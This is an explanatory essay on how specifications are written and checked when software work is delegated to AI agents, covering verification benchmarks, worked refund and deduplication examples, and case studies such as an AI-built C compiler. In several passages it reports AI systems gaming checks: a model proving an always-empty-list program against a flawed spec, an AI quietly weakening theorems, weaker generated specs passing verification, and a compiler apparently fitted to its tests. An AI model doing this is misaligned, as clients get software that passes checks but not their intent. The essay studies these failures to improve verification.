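# Client-provided and AI-generated specifications in software work delegated to AI

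## Specifications, checks and the client's intent

A specification is a statement of what a program must do. It can be a paragraph of prose, a set of tests, a pair of conditions on a function's inputs and outputs, or a formula in logic. Software engineers use specifications so that one party can build a program and another can judge it. Many people now hand programming work to AI agents, which plan a job, write the code, run it and fix it with little supervision. Someone still has to decide whether the finished program is right. If the client wrote the specification, the program can be checked against a standard from outside the AI. If the AI wrote both, the program can pass just because the code matches the AI's own interpretation of what the client wanted.

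The client is the person or organisation that wants the software, and the client's intent is whatever the client would accept or reject. Much of that intent stays unwritten until something goes against it. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) work through the software for a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying and everyone who has paid to be able to enter. An engineer might simplify this to "one coin, then one visitor, then the next coin". The zoo would reject that version, because a teacher with a school group may want to put in all the coins first and then send the children through. Jackson and Zave treat this as a decision for the customer alone.

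A check is any procedure that compares the program with the specification and returns a pass or a fail. Engineers call this verification. Validation is the separate job of finding out whether the specification matches what the client intends. *IV&V Overview*, NASA's page on its independent software checking, describes verification as the question of whether the team is building the product right, and validation as the question of whether it is building the right product. Easterbrook (2010), in *the difference between verification and validation*, adds that verification needs no subjective judgement if the documents are precise enough, while validation is extremely subjective because it concerns how well a system serves a need in the world. Validation also can't be finished at the start, because requirements change during a project, partly in reaction to the software itself.

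The distinction is worth keeping in delegated work because it separates the part that an AI can finish alone from the part that needs the client. Easterbrook advised working engineers to forget the distinction and treat all the techniques as one toolbox, which is probably sensible for a human team.

### One request, two readings

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a client who asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list of integers. For the list [1,2,3,2,4], the client may want to keep one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or to remove every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. According to Lahiri, a typical language model picks the first reading and writes the function below. The last line is the kind of test that the same model might add.

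```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))

assert remove_duplicates([1, 2, 3, 2, 4]) == [1, 2, 3, 4]
```

The function keeps the first copy of each value and drops the later ones, so the test passes. If the client meant the second reading, the program and the test are wrong in the same way, and more tests based on the same reading would pass too. Some tests can't distinguish the two readings. For example, [1,3,4] has no repeats, so both readings give [1,3,4].

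Lahiri fixes this by writing the second reading as a postcondition, a condition that the output must satisfy. Every number in the result must occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input must be in the result. The program above now fails, because its output contains 2, which occurs twice in the input. But the postcondition still allows [4,3,1], because it doesn't specify an order, and [1,1,3,4], because it doesn't limit how often a number may appear in the result. We don't know whether the client cares about the order, but they would surely object to the second 1.

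### From a passed check to what the client needs

Let P be the program, S the specification and I the client's intent. For an input x, the program produces an output P(x), the specification allows a set of outputs S(x), and the client would accept a set of outputs I(x). A passed check establishes, at best, that

P(x) ∈ S(x) for every input x that S covers.

The client needs

P(x) ∈ I(x) for every input x that the client cares about.

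The second statement follows from the first if two conditions hold. S must cover every input the client cares about, and for each of those inputs the client must accept every output S allows (S(x) ⊆ I(x)). *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) sets the problem up in much the same way. Checking P against S, however thoroughly, provides no evidence for either condition. If one of them fails, the program may still be right, by luck or because the AI understood the request better than its specification suggests, but passing the check is no reason to believe so.

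Programs that act on the world outside the computer need something more. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked this out in the 1990s, most fully in a 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". Zave describes the paper as explaining the precise nature of requirements, specifications and domain knowledge. In the definitions that the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page takes from it, a requirement expresses what the customer desires, domain knowledge describes the environment as it is without or in spite of the machine, and a specification is a property that engineers can implement directly and that supports the requirement. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation as

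E, S ⊢ R

which means that the requirement R follows from the environment assertions E together with the specification S, and from nothing else about the environment.

In Jackson's example, a customer wants a lift car to stop at the floor. The software has no direct access to the car's position; it can only switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor. The specification therefore requires it to switch the motor off when the sensor comes on. This works for a rising car because the sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops, which leaves it a quarter of an inch short. If wear lets the car rise 12 inches instead, it stops almost four inches too high, even though the software still meets its specification. Office software can fail in the same way if it relies on a false assumption, such as that no two customers share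 an email address.

### How a specification goes wrong

A specification is too weak when it allows behaviour that the client would reject. *The Specification Spectrum*, an Imperial College London essay on reducing the guesswork in AI-written code, recommends testing a sorting function on thousands of random lists. Its sample test seems to be unintentionally too weak, since it checks only that no element of the result is larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The extreme case is a vacuous specification, which any program satisfies.

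Experts also write faulty specifications. *DafnyCert* (2026) reports that IronSpec, a toolkit for testing specifications, found ten specification bugs in six systems that already had machine-checked proofs. Each bug allowed an incorrect implementation to satisfy the specification.

A specification is too strong when it rejects behaviour that the client would accept, as a rule that coins and visitors must alternate would have done at the zoo. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a program that must return the first position of a number in a sorted list, or -1 if the number is absent. One of their faulty specifications doesn't allow -1, so a correct "not found" answer fails. This is usually the more visible error, since a check fails and someone may ask why. But an agent told to make the check pass may break a correct program to do so.

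Preconditions, the conditions that a function's inputs must meet, turn this around. Another of the faulty specifications in Agarwal and colleagues requires the list to be strictly increasing, although the client's lists may contain repeats. That looks strict, but the strictness falls on the inputs, and a proof against this specification would establish nothing about a list such as [10,20,20,20,30]. A precondition that is too strong makes the specification as a whole too weak. (Researchers often call a specification sound if it does not reject correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues use the two words the other way round.)

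A specification can also be about the wrong thing. Jackson cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, to which a misleading control panel contributed. An indicator showed a valve as shut when it was open. The operators needed the indicator to show the valve's position, but it showed whether there was current in the electromagnet that worked the valve. If the specification had been "the light must match the current", the indicator could have passed every test. Such a specification is both too weak and too strong. In the duplicates example, the test accepts [1,2,3,4] and rejects [1,3,4]. This fault deserves a separate name because adding conditions, the usual fix for a weak specification, does not correct the misreading. Easterbrook, replying to a reader, attributed most software-related accidents to a failure to validate, but gave no figures.

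### Tests, contracts and proofs

How much a check covers is separate from how good the specification is. A test runs the program P on a chosen input x and checks whether the output is one the specification allows, P(x) ∈ S(x). A passing test establishes this only for that input. If a developer and a model both forget the same case, such as an integer overflow, the test suite passes and the program breaks in use, as Imperial College London's essay points out.

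A runtime contract is a precondition or postcondition in the code that the computer checks every time the function runs, so it covers inputs that nobody thought to test. These checks slow the program somewhat, and they detect a fault only after it has occurred, perhaps in front of a customer. With Lahiri's postcondition in place, the first list with a repeated number would make the check fail.

A machine-checked proof covers every input that the precondition allows. A program verifier, such as Dafny, Verus or Lean, takes the code, the specification and any proof steps it can't find itself, and accepts the program only if the reasoning is valid. Kleppmann (2025, *Prediction*) observes that it doesn't matter if an AI hallucinates while writing a proof, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again. Proofs used to be too expensive for nearly everyone. The seL4 operating-system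 kernel had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years. Kleppmann expects that AI will make proofs vastly cheaper and that the hard part will then be defining the specification correctly.

However, a proof doesn't protect against misreading what the client wants. One could prove that, for every list of integers, the `dict.fromkeys` program keeps exactly one copy of each number, but if the client wanted [1,3,4], the proof would be about the wrong program.

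### Who writes what

Since no check of P against S can repair S, a lot depends on who wrote it.

In the oldest arrangement, the client writes the specification and the AI writes the code. If the code passes a check against that specification, the pass is evidence from outside the AI, although clients forget requirements and writing a specification can be a lot of work. Imperial College London's essay argues that a full formal specification of a messy real application is often longer and harder to write than the application. Kleppmann calls writing the specification vastly easier than writing the proof by hand, which doesn't contradict the essay, because the essay compares the specification with the application. Neither claim helps much if the client can't read formal notation.

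Alternatively, the AI writes the specification and the client approves it. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) describes a common workflow in which a model turns a plain-language requirement into a formal specification, writes code to match, and then proves that the code matches. A theorem prover can check the code and the proof. Automatic type checking catches malformed specifications but does not establish that they match what the user wanted. Lahiri makes the stronger claim that the user is the only final authority on whether a specification is correct. The match between specification and intent therefore rests entirely on the client's approval, which is about as reliable as the client's understanding of what they approved.

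The AI may also write the specification, the code and the tests, with nobody reviewing any of them. The duplicates example is a small case of this. The problem is worse if the AI reads the finished code while writing the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* that the specification can then copy the program's bug, so the faulty program passes verification when a faithful specification should make it fail. NASA asks that independent checkers have their own expertise, organisation and budget, but an AI that checks its own code against its own specification has no comparable separation.

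Partial versions of this are already common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Some 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so benefits from the impression that people can't keep up with AI-generated code.

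The software jobs given to AI have also grown longer. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, rates a software task by the time a human expert would need for it. Early in 2026, a member of its staff wrote in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded around half the time on tasks of about five hours. Newer models take on longer tasks. Few clients will read all the code that such tasks produce, even if they can read code.

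Osmani (2026), who two years earlier recommended reviewing every generated line, now accepts in *The Code Nobody Reads* that agents can do most of the reviewing for some changes, provided that a person is responsible for the decision to ship. Kleppmann looks forward to ignoring AI-generated code altogether, the way programmers ignore the machine code that a compiler produces. This comparison holds only if the client has a substitute for the source code, which programmers write themselves and can read. A specification that the client wrote or understood could be that substitute, but the instruction "remove duplicates" alone could not.

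## Working from a specification the client supplies

Clients can often supply more than an instruction. A company that wants an old program replaced has the program and usually its tests. Someone who needs software to read a file format can point to the published standard, and a few clients can write a formal specification or pay someone to write one. These materials all exist before the AI starts work, but they often capture less of the client's intent than they seem to.

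### Formal statements

A formal statement defines what must hold for every allowed input, so the client can ask for a proof. AI models now write many of these proofs, and researchers have measured how often the models succeed when someone else supplies the statement.

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) tests models on vericoding, in which a model receives a formal specification with gaps for the program and the proof and has to fill them in. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, of which 3,029 are for Dafny, 2,334 for Verus and 7,141 for Lean. On most tasks the models had five attempts, and they saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. A filter rejected answers that told the verifier to assume what it should have checked.

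The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model reached 67.5% in Dafny (Claude Opus 4.1), 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean (both GPT-5). The rates cover 6,861 of the 12,504 tasks. They exclude tasks whose specifications failed quality checks, as well as 4,006 Lean tasks that the researchers reported separately because their weaker specifications allowed more trivial solutions.

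The Lean figure is now badly out of date. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks in May 2026. Under roughly the original conditions, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, barely more than GPT-5's 22.5% on the same tasks. Yao then let the model reason, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library. It solved 60.3% with ten model calls per task and 95.0% with fifty. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from how the test was run. The 95% isn't directly comparable with the 27%, because Yao left out the subsets whose specifications came from sources such as automatic translations of documentation or informal Python code.

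Most clients with existing software need a proof about that software. Li and Wang (2026), in *AutoSpec*, translated 159 Rust programs mechanically into Lean and wrote a specification for each by hand. In November 2026 they reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved 73.0% of them, against 3.8% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. It proved 89.2% of the smaller programs but only 50.0% of the larger ones, which average 289 lines. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 93 to 100 of 100 tasks from another set of software proofs, though the researchers didn't try the full set of 500. When an agent fails, the client doesn't learn much, because the program may be wrong or the agent may not have found the proof.

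Writing the specification takes most of the client's effort. Li and Wang's specifications average 87 lines, for programs that average 171. For their tensor programs, which work on arrays of numbers, the specifications are longer than the code (76 lines against 40). These programs are mostly well-known algorithms, so Li and Wang could borrow definitions from a large library of formal mathematics, but a client has no such library for its billing rules.

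Even a good statement may describe something simpler than the program that runs. Li and Wang replaced floating-point numbers with exact rational or real numbers, and many fixed-width integers with integers of unlimited size. Their proofs therefore cover the algorithm but not rounding errors, and often not overflow.

The client also has to make sure the AI proves the statement they supplied. In UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026), a researcher describes using an AI to prove theorems from their own paper. While double-checking the work, they noticed that the AI had added restrictions to some of the theorems. Each extra restriction makes a theorem easier to prove but less useful. Li and Wang guarded against this with a tool that rejects any proof whose theorem differs from the original, which seems a sensible precaution for any client.

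Bursuc and colleagues added a plain-language description to the formula for the tasks from one source and found no significant improvement. The share of tasks solved by at least one model went from 87.3% to 86.6% in Dafny and from 46.8% to 37.8% in Verus. But the score counts accepted proofs, and the description doesn't affect whether the verifier accepts a proof. The score would be the same if the description led a model to write the program the client meant instead of another program that the formula also allows.

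### A formula that accepts the empty list

This difference matters in LC0033, one of the benchmark's Lean tasks. The program should sort a list of integers and remove the duplicates. For the list [5,3,5,2,3,3,9,0,123], it should return [0,2,3,5,9,123]. In slightly simplified notation, the specification is:

```text
for every x:  x ∈ out  ⟺  (x ∈ in  and  count(x, out) = 1)
and out is in ascending order
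```

The specification has a flaw that is easy to miss. It requires that a value be in the output exactly when the value is in the input and the output contains it once. An empty output meets this condition for any input. A model wrote a program that always returns the empty list, and Lean accepted the proof that the program meets the specification.

If a value x is in the output, the left side of the ⟺ is true, so the right side must also be true, which means x comes from the input and occurs only once in the output. If x is not in the output, the left side is false, and the right side is also false because the count is 0, so the condition holds even if x is in the input. The formula therefore rules out repeats and values that are not in the input, but it doesn't require the output to contain anything.

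An output passes if it is an ascending list, without repeats, of values from the input. The example has six distinct values: 0, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 123. Each can be present or absent, and any selection has only one ascending order, so there are 2^6 = 64 acceptable outputs, including [], [9] and [0,2,3,5,9]. The client wants only one of them. An input with 20 distinct values would have more than a million acceptable outputs.

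The repair is easy to get wrong. Suppose we drop the output from the left side and write:

```text
for every x:  x ∈ in  ⟺  count(x, out) = 1
```

Every input value must now appear exactly once, so the empty list fails. But a value that isn't in the input only needs a count other than 1, and a count of 2 will do. The output [0,2,3,5,7,7,9,123] passes, although 7 was never in the list. A correct version separates the conditions:

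```text
for every x:  x ∈ out  ⟺  x ∈ in
no value occurs more than once in out
out is in ascending order
```

The first line fixes which values appear, the second how many times each one appears, and the third their order. Together they allow exactly one output for each input.

Bursuc and colleagues took the faulty formula from CLEVER, an earlier benchmark for verified programming. The correct output for the example was in the same file, but in a comment, which Lean ignores. Running the proved program once on that example would have exposed the problem.

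LC0033 was not an isolated case. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and source. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. Many of these faults came from AI translation between the three languages, so a careful client might make fewer of them, but clients who write their own formulas can make the same mistakes.

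### A published standard

The client doesn't have to write a published standard, and it specifies the details that other people's software depends on. Standards are usually prose, though, so someone still has to turn them into checks.

Zstandard, a file compression format, has a public standard. Adam Langley wrote a decompressor for it in Lean and described the work in *We have proof automation now* (2026), on his blog ImperialViolet. He found the standard quite terse and had to read one section half a dozen times.

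A Zstandard decoder uses a table of states, each of which stands for a symbol. The decoder outputs the symbol, reads a certain number of bits from the file and adds them to a baseline to get the next state. A symbol with a probability of one half gets about half the states. The file contains the symbols' probabilities but not the table, so every decoder has to build the same table from them.

The standard gives the method for building the table and three sample results. Langley wrote the function that builds it and used the three samples as tests. A theorem then covered all possible lists of probabilities. Whenever the function produces a table, the following four properties hold:

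- The table has the right number of states.
- Each symbol has the number of states that its probability calls for.
- From every state, the baseline plus any bits the decoder may read gives the number of a state that exists.
- For every symbol with a non-zero probability, and every possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

Langley illustrates the last property with a table of 16 states, numbered 0 to 15, five of which stand for the symbol B. Each of the five leads to one range of states (0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 or 12–15), and together the ranges cover all 16 states without overlap.

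Several models could prove the theorem by themselves in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20-a-month subscription's quota. For comparison, Langley cites the seL4 engineers, who spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. The models had to change his table-building code because its original style was hard to reason about. Langley confirmed that Lean accepted the proofs and that they had no gaps. He doesn't say whether he or a model wrote the statement of the theorem, so it isn't clear that the specification was fully client-provided.

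The four properties are useful, but they don't replace the standard. Suppose the function built the correct table and then swapped two rows. All four properties would still hold, because none of them depends on which state has which number, but the decoder would misread real files. A function that never produced a table would also satisfy the theorem, since the theorem applies only when the function produces one. The three samples should catch both faults, even though they cover only three inputs. A client with a standard should probably ask for both kinds of check.

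### An existing test suite

Tests are probably the kind of specification clients have most often. They take little work to supply if they already exist, but they specify the program's behaviour only on the inputs they include.

Early in 2026, Anthropic tried this on a large scale with a C compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions. Carlini describes the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the company's own account. He ran 16 agents, using Claude Opus 4.6, for two weeks, which cost just under $20,000. He asked for an optimizing compiler that was compatible with GCC, a long-established free compiler, and could compile the Linux kernel. He left most of the design to the agents.

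Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the tools around them. He warns that the checks must be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem. He looked for good existing test suites, but these weren't enough by themselves, so he also wrote scripts to build open-source programs and added tests when he saw the agents make new kinds of mistake.

The agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build a working Linux system for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Carlini also reports that it can't build every project, and that the code it generates is less efficient than what GCC produces with all optimizations switched off. For one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, it calls GCC, which Carlini describes as cheating.

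*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, by Leonardo de Moura, is much harsher. De Moura created Lean and argues for proofs where others rely on tests. He claims the compiler hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite and will not generalize, but he gives no example.

The closest thing to one comes from Chris Lattner, who created Clang, another widely used C compiler. Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, thought several design choices suggested the compiler was optimized for passing tests. One of his examples, which *The Claude C compiler* (2026) reprints, is that the compiler doesn't seem to parse system headers, the files that describe what the operating system offers to C programs. Instead, the parts its tests need are built in. This shortcut would fail for a program that needs something else from those files, but it's a milder fault than storing the expected answers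 to the tests, which a reader might take de Moura to be alleging.

Random testing gives a better idea of how far the compiler generalizes. Regehr (2026) used Csmith and YARPGen, two tools from his research group that generate random C programs. Earlier tests with them had found that the compiler, despite its 99% pass rate, silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr then had another AI agent, OpenAI's Codex, fix the bugs he found with YARPGen. After 11 fixes, he ran about 200,000 tests with each tool and found no more wrong code.

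De Moura was therefore right that passing the tests didn't make the compiler correct. But his prediction that the compiler wouldn't generalize looks too strong. Regehr points out that it could easily have been too specialized for its original tests to be repaired, but it wasn't. Regehr's result holds only for the parts of C that the two tools generate, and he has no doubt that there are more bugs elsewhere.

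Compilers written by people fail random tests too. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler tested silently generated wrong code for some valid program. But Regehr finds that most bugs in mature compilers are in the optimizer. The bugs in Claude's compiler were more basic, the kind people make when they haven't read the C standard closely.

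The same line of work gives some support to De Moura's preference for proof. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes researchers who described CompCert as apparently unbreakable after spending about six CPU-years trying to break it. CompCert is a compiler whose developers proved its optimizations correct.

The tests also left out most of the invalid code that a compiler should reject, so the agent had little reason to make its compiler reject it. The C standard has 80 clauses that require compilers to report certain errors, such as arithmetic on a whole data structure. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found that Claude's compiler misses many of these errors, and attributed this to training data made up of code that compiles. Free tests for these clauses exist, and Carlini could have added them.

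### A reference program

The agents got stuck on the Linux kernel because compiling it was one huge task and they all kept running into the same bug. Carlini solved this by using GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler for the rest. If the kernel worked, those remaining files weren't the problem. If it broke, the agents could narrow the search by compiling some of those files with GCC instead. GCC served as a reference program, an existing program whose behaviour the new one has to match.

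A reference program specifies the result for every input it can handle, including inputs the client never thought about. If the client already has one, supplying it takes almost no effort. Kling (2026) used a reference program to move part of the JavaScript engine in Ladybird, a web browser, from C++ to Rust. He steered AI agents with hundreds of small prompts and required the new code to produce byte-for-byte the same output as the old. The port came to about 25,000 lines and took about two weeks. Kling estimates that it would have taken him several months by hand. Ladybird (2026) reports no regressions on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard JavaScript test suite, or on 12,461 of the project's own tests.

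But a faithful copy has the same bugs as the original. If the C++ code deviates from the JavaScript standard somewhere, the Rust code should deviate in the same way. "No regressions" means only that nothing got worse. A client who wants some of the old behaviour changed has to list the exceptions.

A client without an old program can write a simple one for the purpose. For LC0033, one line of Python is enough:

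```python
def reference(numbers):
    return sorted(set(numbers))
```

This allows exactly one output for each list, and many clients who would struggle with the logical formula could see that it's right. De Moura recommends this approach, in which the client and the AI write a slow program that is obviously correct, and the AI then writes a fast one and proves the two equivalent. The developers of lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, are taking this approach. The client has to understand the slow program, because otherwise it is just another of the AI's guesses.

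The method can also specify more than the client needs. In the earlier duplicates example, the client may not care about the order of the numbers, but a reference program has to return them in some order. A faster program that used a different order would fail for no good reason, unless the client ignored order when comparing the results.

Proving that two programs are equivalent can still be too hard. Langley's decompressor was ten times slower than the standard tool, and he wondered whether AI could write fast assembly code and prove that it matched his Lean functions. This worked for tiny functions, but neither he nor the models he tried could get it to scale. Without such a proof, the client can run both programs on many random inputs and compare the results. Regehr got about 200,000 such comparisons from one overnight run of Csmith.

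## Having the AI write the specification from informal instructions

Some clients have no old program, test suite or standard to supply, only a few sentences about what they want. The AI can turn those sentences into a specification before it writes any code. But they rarely cover every detail, so the AI has to decide the rest.

### Deriving a specification from two sentences

A careful derivation has five steps:

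1. Collect everything the client has supplied, including examples, messages and sample data.
2. List the ambiguities, meaning the questions whose answers would change what the program does.
3. Choose a form for the specification, such as tests or a postcondition.
4. Write candidate clauses, each covering one behaviour.
5. Record every assumption that the client did not state.

Suppose the owner of an online shop writes: "Customers get their money back if they return an item within 30 days. If they've opened it, they get half." The AI plans a function that takes the amount paid in cents, the number of days and whether the customer opened the item, and returns the refund in cents. It has to make at least six decisions first.

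| Question the owner left open | The AI's choice | Another reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| When do the 30 days start? | On delivery | On the day of the order |
| Does day 30 count? | Yes | No |
| What happens after day 30? | No refund | Store credit |
| What is half of an odd number of cents? | Round down | Round up |
| Does "their money" include the delivery charge? | No | Yes |
| What if the customer refuses the parcel at the door? | The function doesn't cover it | A full refund |

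As tests, the specification might look like this:

```python
assert refund(2000, 10, False) == 2000   # stated
assert refund(2000, 10, True) == 1000    # stated
assert refund(2000, 30, False) == 2000   # assumed: day 30 counts
assert refund(2000, 31, False) == 0      # assumed: nothing after day 30
assert refund(1999, 10, True) == 999     # assumed: half a cent rounds down
```

Without the comments, all five tests would look equally authoritative, although the owner asked for only the first two. The tests also leave gaps. A program that refuses every refund on day 20 would pass. A postcondition covers all the inputs that the precondition allows:

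```python
def refund_is_right(paid, days, opened, result):
    assert paid >= 0 and days >= 0   # assumed: customer accepted delivery
    if days > 30:
        return result == 0           # assumed: day 30 counts, then nothing
    if opened:
        return result == paid // 2   # assumed: half a cent rounds down
    return result == paid
```

Two of the six decisions appear in neither version, because they concern what the inputs mean. One is whether to count days from the order or from delivery. Suppose a customer orders on 1 March, receives the parcel on 12 March and returns the item unopened on 5 April, which is 24 days after delivery but 35 days after the order. The customer gets a full refund or none, depending on which number another part of the program passes to the function, and every check passes either way. The other decision is whether `paid` includes the delivery charge, and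 again every check passes either way.

The table also omits the question of how to refund broken items. A customer who opens the box and finds the item broken gets half their money back, which the owner probably didn't intend. An AI can record only the ambiguities it notices. The research tool TiCoder looks for more by generating several programs from the same request and finding inputs for which they give different results. But this method won't reveal the question about broken items if every program halves the refund for them.

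Some existing workflows include the recording step. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes one for the coding agent Claude Code. The agent interviews the user, one question per message, and then writes down the decision, the discarded alternatives, the consequences and a sign that would justify reopening the decision. Keeping the alternatives seems wise, because "count from delivery" may look like a technicality until the owner sees "count from the order" beside it.

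For a rule this simple, the postcondition nearly restates the program, so the list of assumptions is probably more useful to the owner than the formula.

### Choosing a form

Lahiri ranks forms of specification by how much of the program's behaviour they determine. Tests determine the least, followed by code contracts (runtime contracts), such as the postcondition above. Logical contracts, which are written for program verifiers, come third and can include conditions that no computer can check by running them, such as a claim about every possible integer. Domain-specific languages, which are small languages for one kind of task, determine the most. A specification written in one is complete enough for a tool to generate the program from it.

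Tests and code contracts work in any mainstream programming language, so most clients can use them immediately. Tests can also expose a bad postcondition before anyone uses it in a proof.

Tests and a code contract are enough for the refund function, but not for the shop as a whole. A customer could be refunded twice for the same item, and each refund would still satisfy the postcondition. To prevent this, the AI has to write an invariant, a condition that must always hold, such as "the total refunded on an order never exceeds the total paid". Lahiri argues that one well-chosen invariant for a whole module can replace hundreds of specifications for single functions, which would also leave the client with less to review.

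Internet standards documents describe in prose how the bytes of a network message must be arranged. 3DGen, a system Lahiri helped build, uses AI agents to translate that prose into 3D, a domain-specific language for describing such formats. The agents correct their drafts using automatically generated tests. A tool called EverParse then compiles the finished description into a C or Rust parser, which checks whether incoming bytes form a valid message. The parser comes with a proof that it matches the description and handles memory safely. Lahiri reports verified parsers for 20 standard formats, including DNS, TLS extensions and QUIC.

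The proof starts from the 3D description, so it doesn't cover the translation from prose. Network standards are also unusually well suited to this translation because, unlike a shop owner's description of refunds, they are written so that strangers can build compatible programs from them.

Researchers have also tried generated code contracts on ordinary software. In a 2024 study that Lahiri co-wrote, models wrote postconditions from plain-language descriptions of functions in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. The postconditions caught about one bug in eight, including some missed by Daikon, an older tool that infers conditions from recorded runs of a program and so can't recover intended behaviour that the program never showed. That is useful for conditions that nobody had to write by hand, but a client who relied on them alone would have missed most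 of the bugs. GPT-4 wrote much better postconditions than GPT-3.5, and both models are now long out of date.

### How well models write formal specifications

In four studies from 2026, the best model's success rate ranged from 28% to 87%. The rates differ mostly because the researchers measured different things.

In the Verus-SpecGym experiments, Agarwal and colleagues used 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. An agent had 75 minutes and $2.50 to turn each problem into a precondition and a postcondition for Verus. Hidden tests checked whether the specification accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected invalid inputs and wrong outputs. A specification failed if it got even one test wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

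Many of the faulty specifications were too weak. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that accepted everything they should for 76.6% of the problems, but almost a quarter of those specifications also accepted something they should have rejected. The model could often solve the problems it specified incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which its specification was wrong and each input had only one correct output, and found that it wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them. This is another argument for using a simple reference program as the specification.

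Contest problems are also much more precise than most requests. Problem setters state the limits on every input and give worked examples, because thousands of competitors will complain about omissions. The 77.8% therefore measures how well a model translates a precise description into logic, and gives little idea of how well it would choose between delivery date and order date.

The lowest figure comes from *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Six models wrote specifications for the 164 small Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark, using the language of the proof assistant Rocq. Gemini 3 Pro Preview then tried to prove that each specification accepted the correct outputs, with an average of 756 test cases per problem. It also looked for proofs that the specification accepted any of ten wrong outputs. Gemini's own specifications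 did best, with 46 of 164 (28%) passing, compared with 15.2% for GPT-5 and 14.6% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Human experts did little better than 28%. Specialists in formal verification wrote and cross-checked their own specifications for all 164 problems, and only 50 (30%) passed. A specification failed if Gemini couldn't find a proof for every correct output, even if the specification was right. The 28% therefore largely measures Gemini's ability to write proofs.

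The models' one clear weakness was Rocq's notation. Only 128 of Gemini's specifications compiled, but 36% of those passed, slightly more than the experts' 30%. The ones that compiled may have been for easier problems, though. Yang, Li and colleagues conclude that writing specifications remains a formidable challenge for models. Their results show that models have trouble with the notation, but don't really show that they have trouble getting the meaning right. The models also saw a correct program for each problem, which clients usually can't provide, and a specification derived from code can copy the code's mistakes.

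*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a client's situation because it compares prose with formal input. VeriFast verifies programs that manage memory directly, and it requires many annotations. One function in the study, which adds a value to the end of a list, has 16 lines of code and needs 34 lines of annotations. Most of them are hints for the verifier, and only two lines state what the function requires and guarantees.

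Fan and colleagues gave three models 303 C functions in three versions, one with a plain-language description, one with formal preconditions and postconditions, and one with more complete formal conditions. VeriFast accepted 24.6% of the results from plain language, 29.5% from the formal conditions and 39.9% from the fuller ones. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, all old by now, and 94% of the errors the researchers analysed came from poor knowledge of VeriFast and similar tools, so newer models would probably score higher.

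The results on meaning are more worrying for a client. When the models started from plain language, 114 of 909 specifications (12.5%) were weaker than the description, compared with only 2 of 1,818 when they started from formal conditions. VeriFast doesn't detect this kind of error, so a model that can't prove what the client wanted may still pass verification by writing a weaker specification.

People also found it hard to judge whether a specification matched the intended behaviour. At least two of the researchers checked each one independently, and they often disagreed at first, mainly because the plain-language descriptions were ambiguous. Even the researchers' own specification for the list function is weak. It requires the result to be a list that doesn't loop back on itself, but it doesn't require the list to contain the new value, so a function that returned the old list unchanged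 would satisfy it.

The highest score comes from *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Amazon, Berkeley and Harvard automated a procedure much like the one for the refund rule. A model splits the client's description into requirements that each cover a single behaviour. For "find the most frequent element", the requirements are that the list isn't empty, that no element occurs more often than the result, and that ties follow a set rule. The model then writes tests for each requirement, including wrong outputs that the specification should reject, and records which requirement each test belongs to.

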